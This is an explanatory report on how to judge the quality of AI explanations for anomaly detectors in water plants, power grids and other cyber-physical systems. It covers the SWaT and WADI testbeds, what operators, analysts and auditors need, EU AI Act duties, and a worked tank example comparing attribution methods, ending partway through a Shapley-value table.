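# Evaluating the quality of AI explanations in critical infrastructure and cyber-physical systems

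## Cyber-physical systems and what makes an explanation good

A cyber-physical system uses computers to sense and control a physical process. Examples include power grids, water plants, factories and air traffic control. Their operators use artificial intelligence (AI) to monitor the process, warn of problems and suggest responses, but many of the models are too complicated for anyone to read. An AI explanation is extra information that should show a person why the model gave its output, for instance that an alarm came mostly from the level sensor on one tank. Judging the quality of such explanations is hard, partly because "quality" covers several things, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

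### The control loop

At the front of a water treatment plant, a level sensor measures the height of the raw water in a tank and sends the reading to a controller, a small industrial computer. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the level the engineers want, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a motorized valve on the inlet or a pump on the outlet. When the valve opens, water flows in, the level rises, and the sensor sends a new reading. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a typical plant in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) as many such loops running at once, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Some loops are nested, so that the set point of one depends on a quantity in another. Operators monitor the loops on screens, where they can also change the set points.

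An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the sensors, actuators, controllers and operator screens that run an industrial process. Operational technology (OT) is a broader term for any hardware or software that monitors or controls physical equipment, as distinct from office computing.

A controller acts on the reading, which can be wrong. In *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) describe an attack they staged on this kind of tank in a small working research plant. They held the level reading at 700 mm for 12 minutes and shut off the pump that drains the tank, to make it overflow. The data took nearly two hours to settle. In another attack, they raised the level reading of a later tank to 1,100 mm. The controller started the pump, as it should when a tank is too full, and the real water level sank below its low mark,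 which would eventually have damaged the pumps.

### How a plant differs from an office network

An office network mainly has to protect data, and a reboot usually fixes a crashed server. In operational technology (OT), according to NIST, human safety comes first and protection of the process second. Safety here means functional safety, the protection of people and equipment from physical harm that a control system's failure can cause. OT operators may not be able to reboot a system, must plan outages days or weeks ahead, and keep components in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five in office IT.

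Failures also spread from one system to another. NIST gives the example of a power grid whose control centre loses a microwave communications link. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit may go offline and a substation may lose power. The resulting imbalance may grow into a blackout that affects refineries and water treatment works.

These features of cyber-physical systems affect explanations. Because components feed back on one another, the most abnormal reading in a plant may be several steps away from the fault. An operator may have only minutes to act. Serious failures are also rare, so there are few past cases on which to test a model.

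### What AI does there

The main jobs are these:

- Anomaly and intrusion detection looks for departures from normal behaviour, in the readings of the process or in the traffic on the control network.
- Fault diagnosis names the kind of fault. It usually needs labelled examples of each kind, which few plants have.
- Forecasting estimates a future quantity, such as electricity demand or the date by which a generator will need repair.
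- Recommendation proposes a control action, which a human operator may accept or reject.

CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology that places predictive models mostly near the equipment and large language models mostly in the business offices, working on exported data. The guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Among the risks it lists are over-reliance on AI and a lack of explainability, which makes it hard for engineers to diagnose and correct a model's errors. As part of the remedy, it advises operators to ask for explainable outputs. That helps only if the explanations are good, because a persuasive bad one could make over-reliance worse.

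### How a prediction-based anomaly detector works

Much of the research on explanation quality in this field concerns anomaly detectors. An anomaly detector is a model that learns normal behaviour and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. The common design works by prediction. Engineers train the model on recordings of normal operation only, and it learns to predict the next reading of every sensor and actuator from a window of the readings just before. Once in service it makes the same prediction at every moment, and the software compares the prediction with what the plant reports. For a plant with $d$ channels and a window of $h$ past states:

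$$\hat{x}_t = F(x_{t-h}, \ldots, x_{t-1}), \qquad s_t = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(x_{t,j} - \hat{x}_{t,j}\right)^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of all readings at time $t$, $\hat{x}_t$ is the model's prediction of that list, and $s_t$ is the anomaly score, which is the summed error divided by the number of channels. The detector raises an alarm when $s_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. In the water tank, if the inlet valve is open and the outlet pump is off, the model predicts a rising level. If the reading is stuck at 700 mm, the gap between it and the prediction grows each second, which raises the score.

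The threshold $\tau$ determines how many false alarms operators get. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) uses neural-network detectors with a window of 50 past readings and sets $\tau$ at the 99.95th percentile of the error on held-out normal data. One normal moment in 2,000 therefore exceeds the threshold even if the plant doesn't change. At one reading a second, that is about 43 moments a day, though they would tend to come in bunches. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work for the claim that one false alarm every six months can be too many for an industrial site.

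This design is attractive because it needs no examples of attacks, which, as Fung and colleagues note, are rare and hard to generalize from. But anything new raises the score, including a harmless change in how the plant runs. The score is also a single sum for the whole plant, so an alarm doesn't show where to look. Breaking that sum down requires an attribution, an explanation that gives each input, such as a sensor, a score for its part in the model's output. The simplest attribution lists the channels with the largest prediction errors; others vary the model's inputs or compute its gradients.

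### The SWaT and WADI testbeds

Plant owners rarely publish their data, so researchers rely heavily on two scaled-down water systems at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. One is SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), where Goh and colleagues tampered with the tanks. It treats raw water in six stages, including chemical dosing, ultrafiltration and reverse osmosis, and produces about 19 litres of filtered water a minute. Goh and colleagues ran it continuously for 11 days and recorded 51 sensors and actuators every second. After seven days without attacks, they spent four days attacking it by altering data packets sent between the supervisory computers and the controllers. Of the 36 attacks they report, 26 targeted a single sensor or actuator.

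WADI (Water Distribution) extends SWaT with a network of distribution pipes. *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, from the university's security centre, iTrust, describes a recording of 123 sensors and actuators over 14 days of normal operation and two further days with 15 attacks.

The attack log makes these recordings valuable for judging explanations. It lists the start and end of each attack and the component the attackers manipulated, so a researcher can check whether an explanation names the right component. Hardly any real incidents come with such a record.

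The data have problems too. The number of SWaT attacks varies by source: the original paper has 36, the dataset's home page, iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, has 41, and Fung and colleagues use 32. Percentages of "the SWaT attacks" in different papers may therefore have different denominators. Koistinen and colleagues point out that one very long attack accounts for more than 40% of all the attack moments, so any detector that catches it gets an inflated score. The log also records the attackers' actions, not the state of the water. According to *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), the effects of an attack can take several minutes to show and can outlast it, so some moments labelled "normal" come from a plant that is still disturbed.

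Probably the most awkward problem is that normal operation changed between the training days and the test days. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) set a threshold on the errors of each of five detectors so that only 1% of normal training moments exceeded it. On the test recording, between 78% and 80% of normal moments exceeded the threshold for four of the detectors. The exception, at 1.3%, was GeCo, which derives explicit process models from normal operation. With the other four, many of the alarms that an explanation method had to account for would be false.

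Both testbeds are also small water systems from one laboratory, and researchers staged the attacks on them. It is unclear how far the results carry over to a power grid or a chemical plant.

### Four questions about an explanation

Some models, such as short lists of rules or small equations, serve as their own explanations because a person can follow them from input to output. The literature calls these explanations intrinsic. Neural networks are usually explained post hoc, meaning that a separate method computes the explanation after training. A post hoc explanation can misdescribe the model, but this is much less likely when a person can read the model itself. Some designs, such as networks with attention, fall between the two. They compute weights for how strongly each sensor draws on every other one. These weights are part of the model, but Koistinen and colleagues report the objection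 that weights learned purely from data need not match physical causes in the plant.

When a paper reports that its explanations are good, it may be answering any of four questions:

- **Faithfulness:** does the explanation reflect what the model actually used?
- **Root-cause accuracy:** does it point to the component that really caused the anomaly?
- **Plausibility:** does it agree with what experts expect?
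- **Better decisions:** do people who see it judge and act better than people who don't?

Evaluators need evidence about the model to test an explanation's faithfulness, evidence about the plant to test its root-cause accuracy, experts' judgments to test its plausibility, and observations of people at work to test its effect on decisions.

The best-known distinction is between faithfulness and plausibility. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) traces it to a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, which defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. A persuasive explanation can still miss the computations that produced the output, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) considers this danger especially serious in high-stakes settings.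 Expert approval is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness. If a model has learned to reason badly, a faithful explanation should look odd to an expert.

Faithfulness and root-cause accuracy are easy to confuse. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that however accurate a model is and however faithful its explanation, the explanation may not describe the system being modeled. Accuracy tests compare the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither checks whether the model's computation matches the process that produces the outcomes in the world, so a claim about causes needs outside evidence, such as an experiment or established theory. Their subject is scientific models, but the argument applies equally to a detector that catches an attack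 on a valve through a side effect two tanks downstream.

It also limits what the attack logs can show. If an explanation fails to name the sensor that the attackers manipulated, the log shows that the explanation missed the cause, but not whether it misreported the model or correctly reported a model that had used something else.

People's ratings of an explanation are an unreliable guide to whether it helps them make correct decisions. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 32 online participants looked at product photographs with a model's verdict and explanation, then answered whether the verdict seemed correct and whether the explanation helped. An explanation counted as effective if the participant found it helpful and judged correctly, and as misleading if the participant found it helpful and judged wrongly. Participants rated two of the systems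 about equally, at 84.2% and 81.7% helpful or partly helpful, but the second was substantially more likely to mislead them. The study is small and the better system was the paper's own, so the comparison between systems deserves some caution. The scoring rule is sound, though, and asking only about helpfulness would have missed the difference.

### A faithful explanation that points to the wrong sensor

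SWaT's second stage has a conductivity sensor, AIT201, which measures salt in the water. *DAICS* (2020) reports that the sensor read between 251 and 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the training data and between 168 and 267 in the test data. A detector that learned the first range will treat much of the second as abnormal. Koistinen and colleagues trained a detector on the 2015 data and set it to give roughly one false alarm every three hours. On a 2017 recording with no attacks, it gave three or four an hour, repeatedly from AIT201 and a few other sensors. They did not investigate the signals in detail, but concluded that the readings had drifted.

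Suppose an attacker freezes the level reading on the first tank while AIT201 is reading low. The score crosses the threshold, mostly because of AIT201, and the explanation ranks AIT201 first. This describes the model correctly, because the score is an average of errors and AIT201 contributed the largest, but it is wrong about the plant, where the cause is the level sensor. A process engineer might well find the explanation plausible, because a drop in conductivity looks like a fault in the chemical dosing. The operator checks the dosing pumps instead of the level sensor, and the tank overflows.

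The same explanation is useful to the engineer who maintains the detector, because a list that keeps naming one drifting sensor is a good reason to recalibrate it. Explanations can also reveal a flaw that a standard test misses. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined a simple detector that scores a photograph of a product by its distance from photographs of products without defects. The detector did well on the standard test, but their explanations showed that part of its score came from fine detail in irrelevant background. When they switched to a better method of resizing the images, which smooths such detail away, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

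## What operators, engineers and regulators need from an explanation

An evaluator has to know who will read an explanation, what that person must decide and how long they have, because the same explanation can mislead an operator and help an engineer. A control-room operator may have less than a minute, while an engineer planning a repair may have weeks. An auditor usually arrives after the event.

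Most of the evidence on these needs comes from interviews, which are a good way to learn what work people do and where it goes wrong. They are less useful for learning which explanation would help, because only experiments on understanding and reliance can settle that question.

### Control-room operators

Each control-room operator at Northumbrian Water, an English utility, handles around 45 alarms an hour, with peaks of 200, according to Softwire's *Reducing alarm overload in water networks with AI and machine learning*. The recommended load is 30. An operator has 80 seconds for each alarm at 45 an hour, and 18 seconds at 200. Softwire is a software company writing about its own client, so it has some interest in making the problem look large. But even the recommended rate allows only two minutes per alarm, and the operator has other work in that time.

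In eighteen seconds, an operator can read the name of one component and perhaps glance at its trend line, but can't read a ranking of 51 sensors. Even a correct explanation can therefore make the operator's position worse by giving them more to read.

The joint guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK treats "lack of explainability" and "operator cognitive load" as separate risks. Under the first it lists longer recovery times and harder troubleshooting, and under the second it lists false alarms that distract operators and lead to further human error. It warns of functional safety risks in both cases. Reducing one risk can worsen the other, because attaching an explanation to every alarm helps with diagnosis but adds to the operator's load. An explanation also doesn't reduce the number of false alarms. At best it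 lets an operator dismiss them faster. In a fictional example about a generator, the agencies require that false alarms be rare and that they come with enough context for staff to act on, which seems the right order of priorities.

AI-based detectors are still uncommon in industrial practice. To learn why, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025), in *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, interviewed 18 practitioners who work on protecting industrial control systems (ICS). A poster about the project (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) lists the interviewees as engineers, vendors, consultants and others who deal with ICS alarms. The practitioners described raising alarms when something is abnormal, coordinating the operators' response, and analysing data to improve the alarm rules. They often struggled with tasks beyond detection, such as diagnosing an alarm.

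A better detector gives a plant more correct alarms, but each one still needs a diagnosis. An explanation that reliably found the cause would help with diagnosis, the part that practitioners find hard. Fung and colleagues accordingly propose AI tools for diagnosis and the other tasks around alarms. The interviews establish this need, but only tests on attacks with a known cause can show whether attribution methods meet it.

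The interviewees also named barriers to adopting AI, including limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. Limited data restricts explanations as well as detectors, because an attribution can only identify channels that the plant records. If nobody logs a valve's position, the explanation will point to a sensor that reacts to the valve instead. To build trust, Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects that demonstrate how transparent the model is. This is sensible, but a pilot run during normal operation would provide little evidence about explanations during an attack.

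A fuller account of what operators ask comes from the EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*. This guidebook reports on a European research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, with 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. The project studied process industries, such as power generation, mining and paper-making, where production runs more or less continuously. Its teams wrote down each requirement as a question that a user might ask. For a power plant, the engineering company ABB and the German operator LEAG designed a dashboard around five of them:

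- Where is the anomaly coming from? The dashboard ranks the signals by importance, which is an attribution.
- How should the signal have looked? It draws the expected curve beside the actual one.
- Has this happened before? It retrieves similar past cases.
- What else was going on? It collects related alarms and other context.
- Can the result be put in a sentence? It generates a short text.

Power plant operators rated the importance ranking most helpful, because it would guide a colleague in the field to the location of the fault. They mostly found the expected curve very helpful too, since their existing systems have nothing like it and they have to compare by hand. Past cases were most useful when the dashboard linked them to logbook entries that suggested a solution, and the list of related alarms saved a manual search. The project added the sentences after the evaluation, so the operators'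 ratings don't cover them.

The operators seem to have judged each explanation by how much searching it would save them. Their preference for the ranking is slightly worrying, because they would use it to send someone to a component, as if it named the cause. The EXPLAIN Project notes that importance scores often rest on correlations, while operators reason about causes. It also observes that designers treat the model and the explainer as separate systems, but operators often don't. If the ranking sends an operator to the wrong pump, the operator will probably lose trust in the alarm too, even if the alarm was right.

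These results are also only ratings of helpfulness. One tool the guidebook suggests is a nine-item satisfaction scale, on which users rate qualities such as whether an explanation was useful, complete and easy to understand. No item checks whether the user reached the right conclusion. The guidebook does recommend combining surveys with interviews, realistic tasks and timing, and the tasks and timing are more informative than the surveys and interviews.

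Some operators have more time because their process is slow. In a pulp mill's digester, a change may take several hours to show any effect, so the operator works from forecasts and wants to know how far to trust them. For a flotation plant, which separates minerals from ore, ABB and the mining company Boliden built a dashboard with an uncertainty band around the forecast, sensor trends, past cases and a list of alternative models. Some participants understood the uncertainty band better than others. The participants found the sensor trends more useful than the list of models. The past cases, which had been well received at the power plant, could confuse people here because the display drew the old trends on top of the current data. An evaluation therefore has to test the explanation on the screen that people will use.

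It is still unclear where explanations should appear. CISA and ASD's ACSC would ideally build AI monitoring tools into the existing operator displays, while the power plant operators preferred an on-demand dashboard. According to the EXPLAIN Project, an explanation inside the process display is easier to relate to what the plant is doing, while a separate one causes less confusion but competes for attention. An evaluator could compare the two placements by timing how long operators take to handle the same alarm with each.

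The same operators insisted that AI should only raise alerts and leave the judgment to them. An operator who makes the final decision needs enough information to disagree with the AI, including any readings that don't fit its conclusion.

### Security analysts

A security analyst has to decide whether an alarm is an attack and, if it is, how to contain it. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners, recruited between November 2021 and September 2022, about machine-learning tools that separate malicious files, traffic and websites from harmless ones. This is mostly office security, so it applies to OT only by analogy. The paper is largely about what analysts need, but only two of the 18 were analysts, and seven were managers.

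Participants complained about more than opacity. Ten named a tool's effectiveness as a factor in choosing it, and ten named its usability. False positives irritated them most. One manager said that customers who find the false positive rate annoying throw the tool out immediately. Better explanations would not make up for constant false alarms. Participants were more forgiving of missed attacks, partly because another tool might catch them.

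Mink and colleagues then described four kinds of explanation: the features that mattered most, a confidence score, similar examples, and the relevant history of the file or address. Between 14 and 16 of the 18 participants expected each kind to help, though two thought none would be enough. Ten would use the explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine would use them to understand the event. Highlighted features and similar examples could serve both purposes, but nobody mentioned using a confidence score to understand an event.

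They disagreed about confidence scores even as a check on the model. One manager would require a manual investigation of anything below 70%, and liked having a number that business people understand. A researcher said that a verdict with 72% confidence makes security people nervous because they want a tool to be either right or wrong. A confidence score is more useful for choosing which cases to review first than for deciding an individual case.

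The two sets of interviews agree on the main point, since ICS practitioners struggle to diagnose alarms and the security practitioners wanted context and a next step. Someone in most control rooms would probably agree with the manager who compared machine-learning alerts to a car's check-engine light. But a security team can compare a suspicious file with known malware, whereas a plant has few past attacks, so its "similar cases" will mostly be faults and maintenance work. Even in office security, participants wanted such examples restricted, for instance to the last 90 to 120 days or to their own network, and one developer found that examples drawn from everywhere confused people.

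Participants were also wary of explanations. A security engineer described an analyst who reads a wrong explanation, concludes that a true alarm was a false positive, and moves on. A satisfaction survey would miss this mistake because the analyst is content until the damage appears. To catch it, an evaluator has to include alarms with wrong explanations and count how many people notice. To guard against such mistakes, an experienced analyst suggested showing all the inconsistent signals behind a verdict and reminding the user that the machine can err.

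Many people most want advice on what to do next, but such advice also adds risk. The manager with the check-engine comparison wanted to know which addresses and ports to block, yet called such specific advice risky because a wrong action can leave the system worse off. Another manager pointed out that a tool's suggestions might conflict with the security team's playbooks, which are sets of predefined responses that its leadership reviews. Both worries are more serious in OT, where closing the wrong valve may not be as easy to undo as blocking the wrong port in an office usually is. A test of actionability should therefore check whether the suggested step agrees with approved procedure and what it would do to the plant if the diagnosis were wrong.

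### Maintenance engineers and model developers

A maintenance engineer can treat an explanation as a hypothesis to test. In the generator example from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the goal is to detect a potential failure 30 days ahead, which leaves time to take measurements. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. An engineer can work with a list of five possible faults if each comes with a reason, even if the first one listed is wrong. In the agencies' example, the main consequence of an error is replacing equipment too early.

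The agencies also set targets for the generator system to cut downtime by 25%, cut maintenance costs by 15% and raise equipment effectiveness by 10%. Those targets would measure the performance of the whole system. To learn what the explanation contributed, the plant would have to compare engineers who had both the prediction and the explanation with engineers who had only the prediction.

The vibration analysts in the EXPLAIN Project monitor rotating machinery, set alarm levels and try to find the source of anomalies, so that maintenance happens before a breakdown. An explanation of one alarm is useful to them partly because it helps them judge whether the alarm level is right. If the same harmless pattern causes an alarm every week, for example, the level needs to change.

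When a model rejects a circuit board, inspectors in electronics factories want to know which inspection criterion the board failed and where the defect is visible. A heat map over the camera image can show the location but not the criterion. Inspectors also need to know who labelled the training data and when the model was last updated. This information has to come from records, because attribution methods don't provide it.

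To check whether a model has learned the right thing, developers need a faithful explanation, one that reveals any features the model shouldn't be relying on. One developer whom Mink and colleagues interviewed imagined a domain expert and a machine-learning expert looking at the highlighted features together. The domain expert would point out anything the network shouldn't have learned, and the two would work out what it should use instead.

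Correcting such a fault takes longer than finding it. An engineer in the same study noted that a faulty rule can be fixed by adding a clause, whereas a model must be retrained on many examples of the case it gets wrong. The EXPLAIN Project found that retraining a complex model can take hours or days. It also warns that operators label similar situations differently depending on their experience, so a developer can't simply feed every correction back into the model.

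Mink and colleagues found that security practitioners didn't always see rules as easier to understand than machine learning, especially when the rules were complex or written by someone else. One manager described staff hunting for the author of a rule to ask what it meant. Evaluators should therefore test a rule-based explanation on people who didn't write the rules.

Developers also have to deal with a model that changes when it is retrained. A researcher in the study wanted to understand how attackers' behaviour had changed between retrainings. In a plant, the corresponding check is to replay old recordings through the new model. If it explains the same attack quite differently, someone should find out why before operators see the new explanations.

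### Auditors and buyers

An auditor has to reconstruct a decision that other people made, possibly with a version of the model that no longer exists. CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish explainability, which concerns why an AI made a specific decision, from transparency, which concerns how the whole system was developed and how it works. The auditor may ask about either, and a convincing explanation of one alarm cannot replace records of the training data and tests, or vice versa.

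The agencies advise logging the AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and logging its actions under an identity distinct from any human user's. It would be prudent to store its explanations too. Some explanation methods rely on random sampling, and engineers may retrain the model after an incident, so an explanation computed later can differ from the one the operator saw. Investigators would need the original to find out, for example, why an operator checked the wrong pump.

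They advise owners to explore interpretable models and explanation tools where possible, but they describe these tools as designed to help AI developers and call it "an open question" whether the tools would be adequate for OT. A purchaser therefore shouldn't count an explanation as a safeguard until someone has tested it.

Purchasers depend on vendors for much of this information, and the low trust that Fung and colleagues found makes the terms of purchase important. The agencies recommend that contracts spell out a product's AI features and that vendors report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. However, a manager told Mink and colleagues that explanations might leak intellectual property, and wanted to redact parts of them depending on how much the vendor trusts the customer. A redacted explanation may still serve an operator, but an auditor would find it hard to check for faithfulness.

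Through a new initiative called SAFERai.power, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is trying to standardize the evidence that vendors and utilities produce in the American power sector (EPRI statement of 6 August 2026, quoted by the American Public Power Association). SAFER stands for safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and reliability. According to the trade magazine T&D World, more than 25 organizations have joined as founding members, including Microsoft, large utilities, grid operators such as PJM, and NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid.

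In EPRI's *SAFERai.power*, the central document is an AI System Risk File. It will record a system's purpose, data origin, limitations, human oversight, test results, conditions of use, monitoring, incidents and triggers for reassessment. EPRI asks the vendor for evidence about the product and the utility for separate evidence about how it has set the product up, on the grounds that a sound product can still be unsafe in a particular place. The same distinction applies to explanations, since those that found the right component on the vendor's own data may still fail at a plant where one sensor has drifted out of the training range.

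EPRI also ties the strength of the safeguards to how much the AI is allowed to do. Its scale runs from systems that only advise, through supervised action and "guarded autonomy", to exceptional autonomous use. At the advisory level, a person can read the explanation before acting. Once the AI acts first, the explanation can only help someone notice and reverse an error, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice them.

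However, SAFERai.power mentions explainability but does not yet measure it. The Risk File's list of contents has no separate entry for explainability. EPRI plans the test protocols for the second half of the first year and the full toolkit for 2028. Until then, a utility that wants to compare two vendors' explanations has to design its own tests.

### European law

The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. In critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Steptoe, these are safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or to supply water, gas, heating and electricity.

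Articles 13 and 14 bear most directly on explanations. In the 2023 wording that the EXPLAIN Project quotes, which predates the final text, Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Both articles describe what people must be able to do without naming a technique, so an attribution chart on the screen is poor evidence of compliance on its own. Convincing evidence would show that operators interpret the output correctly and overrule it when they should.

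These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. These include the infrastructure systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date for the whole annex. The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

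The amendment also narrows the term "safety component". According to its seventh recital, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems that solely assist users, optimize performance or automate a task do not count. Classification therefore depends a good deal on how the provider describes its product. A detector sold to prevent dangerous overflows would presumably qualify, but much the same software sold to help operators run the plant efficiently might not, even if operators came to rely on it just as much. Articles 13 and 14 would then not apply to it.

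People outside the plant have even fewer rights. When an organization uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 of the AI Act gives that person a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision (consolidated text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*). But the article excludes the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III. If an AI safety system leads a water company to cut off water to a street, the residents can't use Article 86 to ask why. The exclusion doesn't change the duties toward the people who operate the system.

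Article 86 already applies, because it falls under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, as set out in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the EU has postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so it is unclear how much practical effect the right has before December 2027, even in the sectors it covers.

The AI Act affects AI in aircraft and industrial machines mostly through other laws. Only a handful of its articles apply directly to products under Section B of its first annex, as the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke (2026) shows. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery into that section and also amended the civil aviation regulation, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. The Act's final provisions, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII* reproduces, amend the laws for such sectors so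 that new rules must take the high-risk requirements into account. The detailed demands on explanations for an aircraft system will therefore come from aviation rules.

### From needs to tests

Each of these needs corresponds to something an evaluator can measure. Time is the one that papers on explanation methods most easily overlook. An explanation helps an operator prevent harm only if

$$t_{\text{alarm}} + t_{\text{explain}} + t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

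where the terms on the left are the time until the alarm sounds, the time to compute the explanation, the time to read and check it, and the time for the response to take effect. The term on the right is the time until damage occurs. Suppose that a tank will overflow ten minutes after an attack begins. If the detector needs four minutes to raise the alarm, the explanation method one, and the operator two, then three minutes remain to stop the inflow. A more accurate method that takes five minutes to run would be useless here and perfectly acceptable for the generator.

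The number of suggestions an evaluation should count also depends on the reader's role. An operator with one colleague in the field needs the right component ranked first or nearly first, while a maintenance engineer can inspect several. Reporting accuracy for the first suggestion, the first three and the first ten would let each reader find the figure that fits their job.

| Who asks | Question | Test |
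|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Which component do I inspect? | Root-cause accuracy: how often the true component is among the first few suggestions |
| Control-room operator | Can I act in time? | Delay from the start of the anomaly to a finished explanation, plus measured reading time, against the time to harm |
| Control-room operator | How far can I trust this forecast? | How often the real value falls inside the uncertainty band, and whether operators read the band correctly |
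| Security analyst | Is this an attack or a false alarm? | Appropriate reliance: correct decisions with and without the explanation, including cases where the explanation is wrong |
| Security analyst | What do I do next? | Actionability: agreement with approved procedure, and the harm the step would do if the diagnosis were wrong |
| Maintenance engineer | What do I check before ordering a repair? | Root-cause accuracy within a list short enough to inspect, and the number of wasted inspections |
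| Model developer | Has the model learned the right thing? | Faithfulness: whether changing the inputs that the explanation ranks highly changes the output |
| Model developer | Did retraining change the reasons? | Stability: explanations of the same recorded events, compared across runs and model versions |
| Buyer | Will it work in my plant? | The same tests, repeated on the plant's own data during a pilot |
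| Auditor | What did the operator see, and why? | Whether the log holds the original explanation, and whether the stored model and inputs reproduce it |
| Regulator | Can staff interpret the output and overrule it? | Observed trials with realistic tasks in which the AI is sometimes wrong |

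## How attribution methods rank sensors and actuators

An attribution method divides the anomaly score among the sensors and actuators, or at least ranks them, so that an operator can look at the top few. Researchers developed most of these methods for images, text or tables, where one input doesn't react to another. Most of the difficulty in applying them to a plant arises because its components affect one another.

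### A tank with three readings

Suppose a pump fills a tank, and a detector watches the pump command $p$, the inflow $f$ and the tank level $l$. Each is a deviation from its normal value, so an undisturbed plant has $p=f=l=0$. The detector has learned that inflow follows the pump command and that level follows inflow. It therefore predicts $f=p$ and $l=f$, and its anomaly score adds the two squared errors:

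$$s = (l-f)^2 + (f-p)^2$$

The simple version leaves out that a real level builds up over time and that a real detector predicts from a window of past readings, but readers can check it by hand.

An attacker now adds 2 to the level reading. The pump and the inflow are still normal, so $(p,f,l)=(0,0,2)$ and the score is 4. The tank appears too full, so the controller turns the pump down and the inflow falls. The readings become $(-2,-2,2)$ and the score rises to 16. The level is still the only false reading, but all three are now abnormal. A good attribution should rank the level first both before and after the controller responds.

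### Ranking by prediction error

The cheapest method ranks the channels by their own prediction errors:

$$e_j = (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

Ranking by error needs only the detector's ordinary output. In the tank, the level's error is 4 before the controller reacts and 16 afterwards, while the inflow's error is 0 both times, so the ranking correctly puts the level first in both cases.

This ranking fails when a false reading distorts the prediction for another channel. If the attacker falsifies the inflow instead, giving readings of $(0,2,0)$, the detector predicts a level of 2. The inflow and the level then each have an error of 4, although the level reading is correct. If the attacker falsifies the recorded pump command, only the inflow has an error. On real attacks, Fung and colleagues found this ranking less accurate than earlier papers had suggested.

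### Replacing one reading at a time

A counterfactual attribution changes a reading and measures how the score responds. It needs a baseline $b$, usually a normal plant state, to supply the replacement values. Fung and colleagues adapted two versions to plant detectors. The subtractive version starts from the actual readings and returns one of them to normal. The additive version starts from the normal state and inserts one actual reading:

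$$c_j^{-} = s(x) - s(x \text{ with } x_j \to b_j), \qquad c_j^{+} = s(b \text{ with } b_j \to x_j) - s(b)$$

Before the controller reacts, both versions assign 4 to the level and 0 to everything else. After it reacts, the subtractive version assigns 12 to the level, 8 to the inflow and −4 to the pump command. The negative value means that returning only the pump to normal would raise the score, because the pump would no longer match the inflow. The additive version assigns 4 to the level, 8 to the inflow and 4 to the pump, so it ranks the inflow sensor first even though that sensor's readings are correct.

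The effect of replacing a reading depends on which other readings are normal at the time, and each version tries only one arrangement.

### Shapley values

Shapley values remove this dependence by averaging over every arrangement. They come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the $d$ readings, and $v(S)$ is the score when the readings in the set $S$ have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. The share of reading $j$ is

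$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all readings. In other words, start from the baseline, switch the readings to their actual values one by one, note how much each switch adds to the score, and average over all possible orders. With three readings there are six orders. After the controller's reaction they give:

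| Order of switching | Added by level | Added by inflow | Added by pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| level, inflow, pump | 4 | 16 | −4 |
| level, pump, inflow | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| inflow, level, pump | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| inflow, pump, level | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| pump, level, inflow | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| pump, inflow, level | 12 | 0 | 4 |
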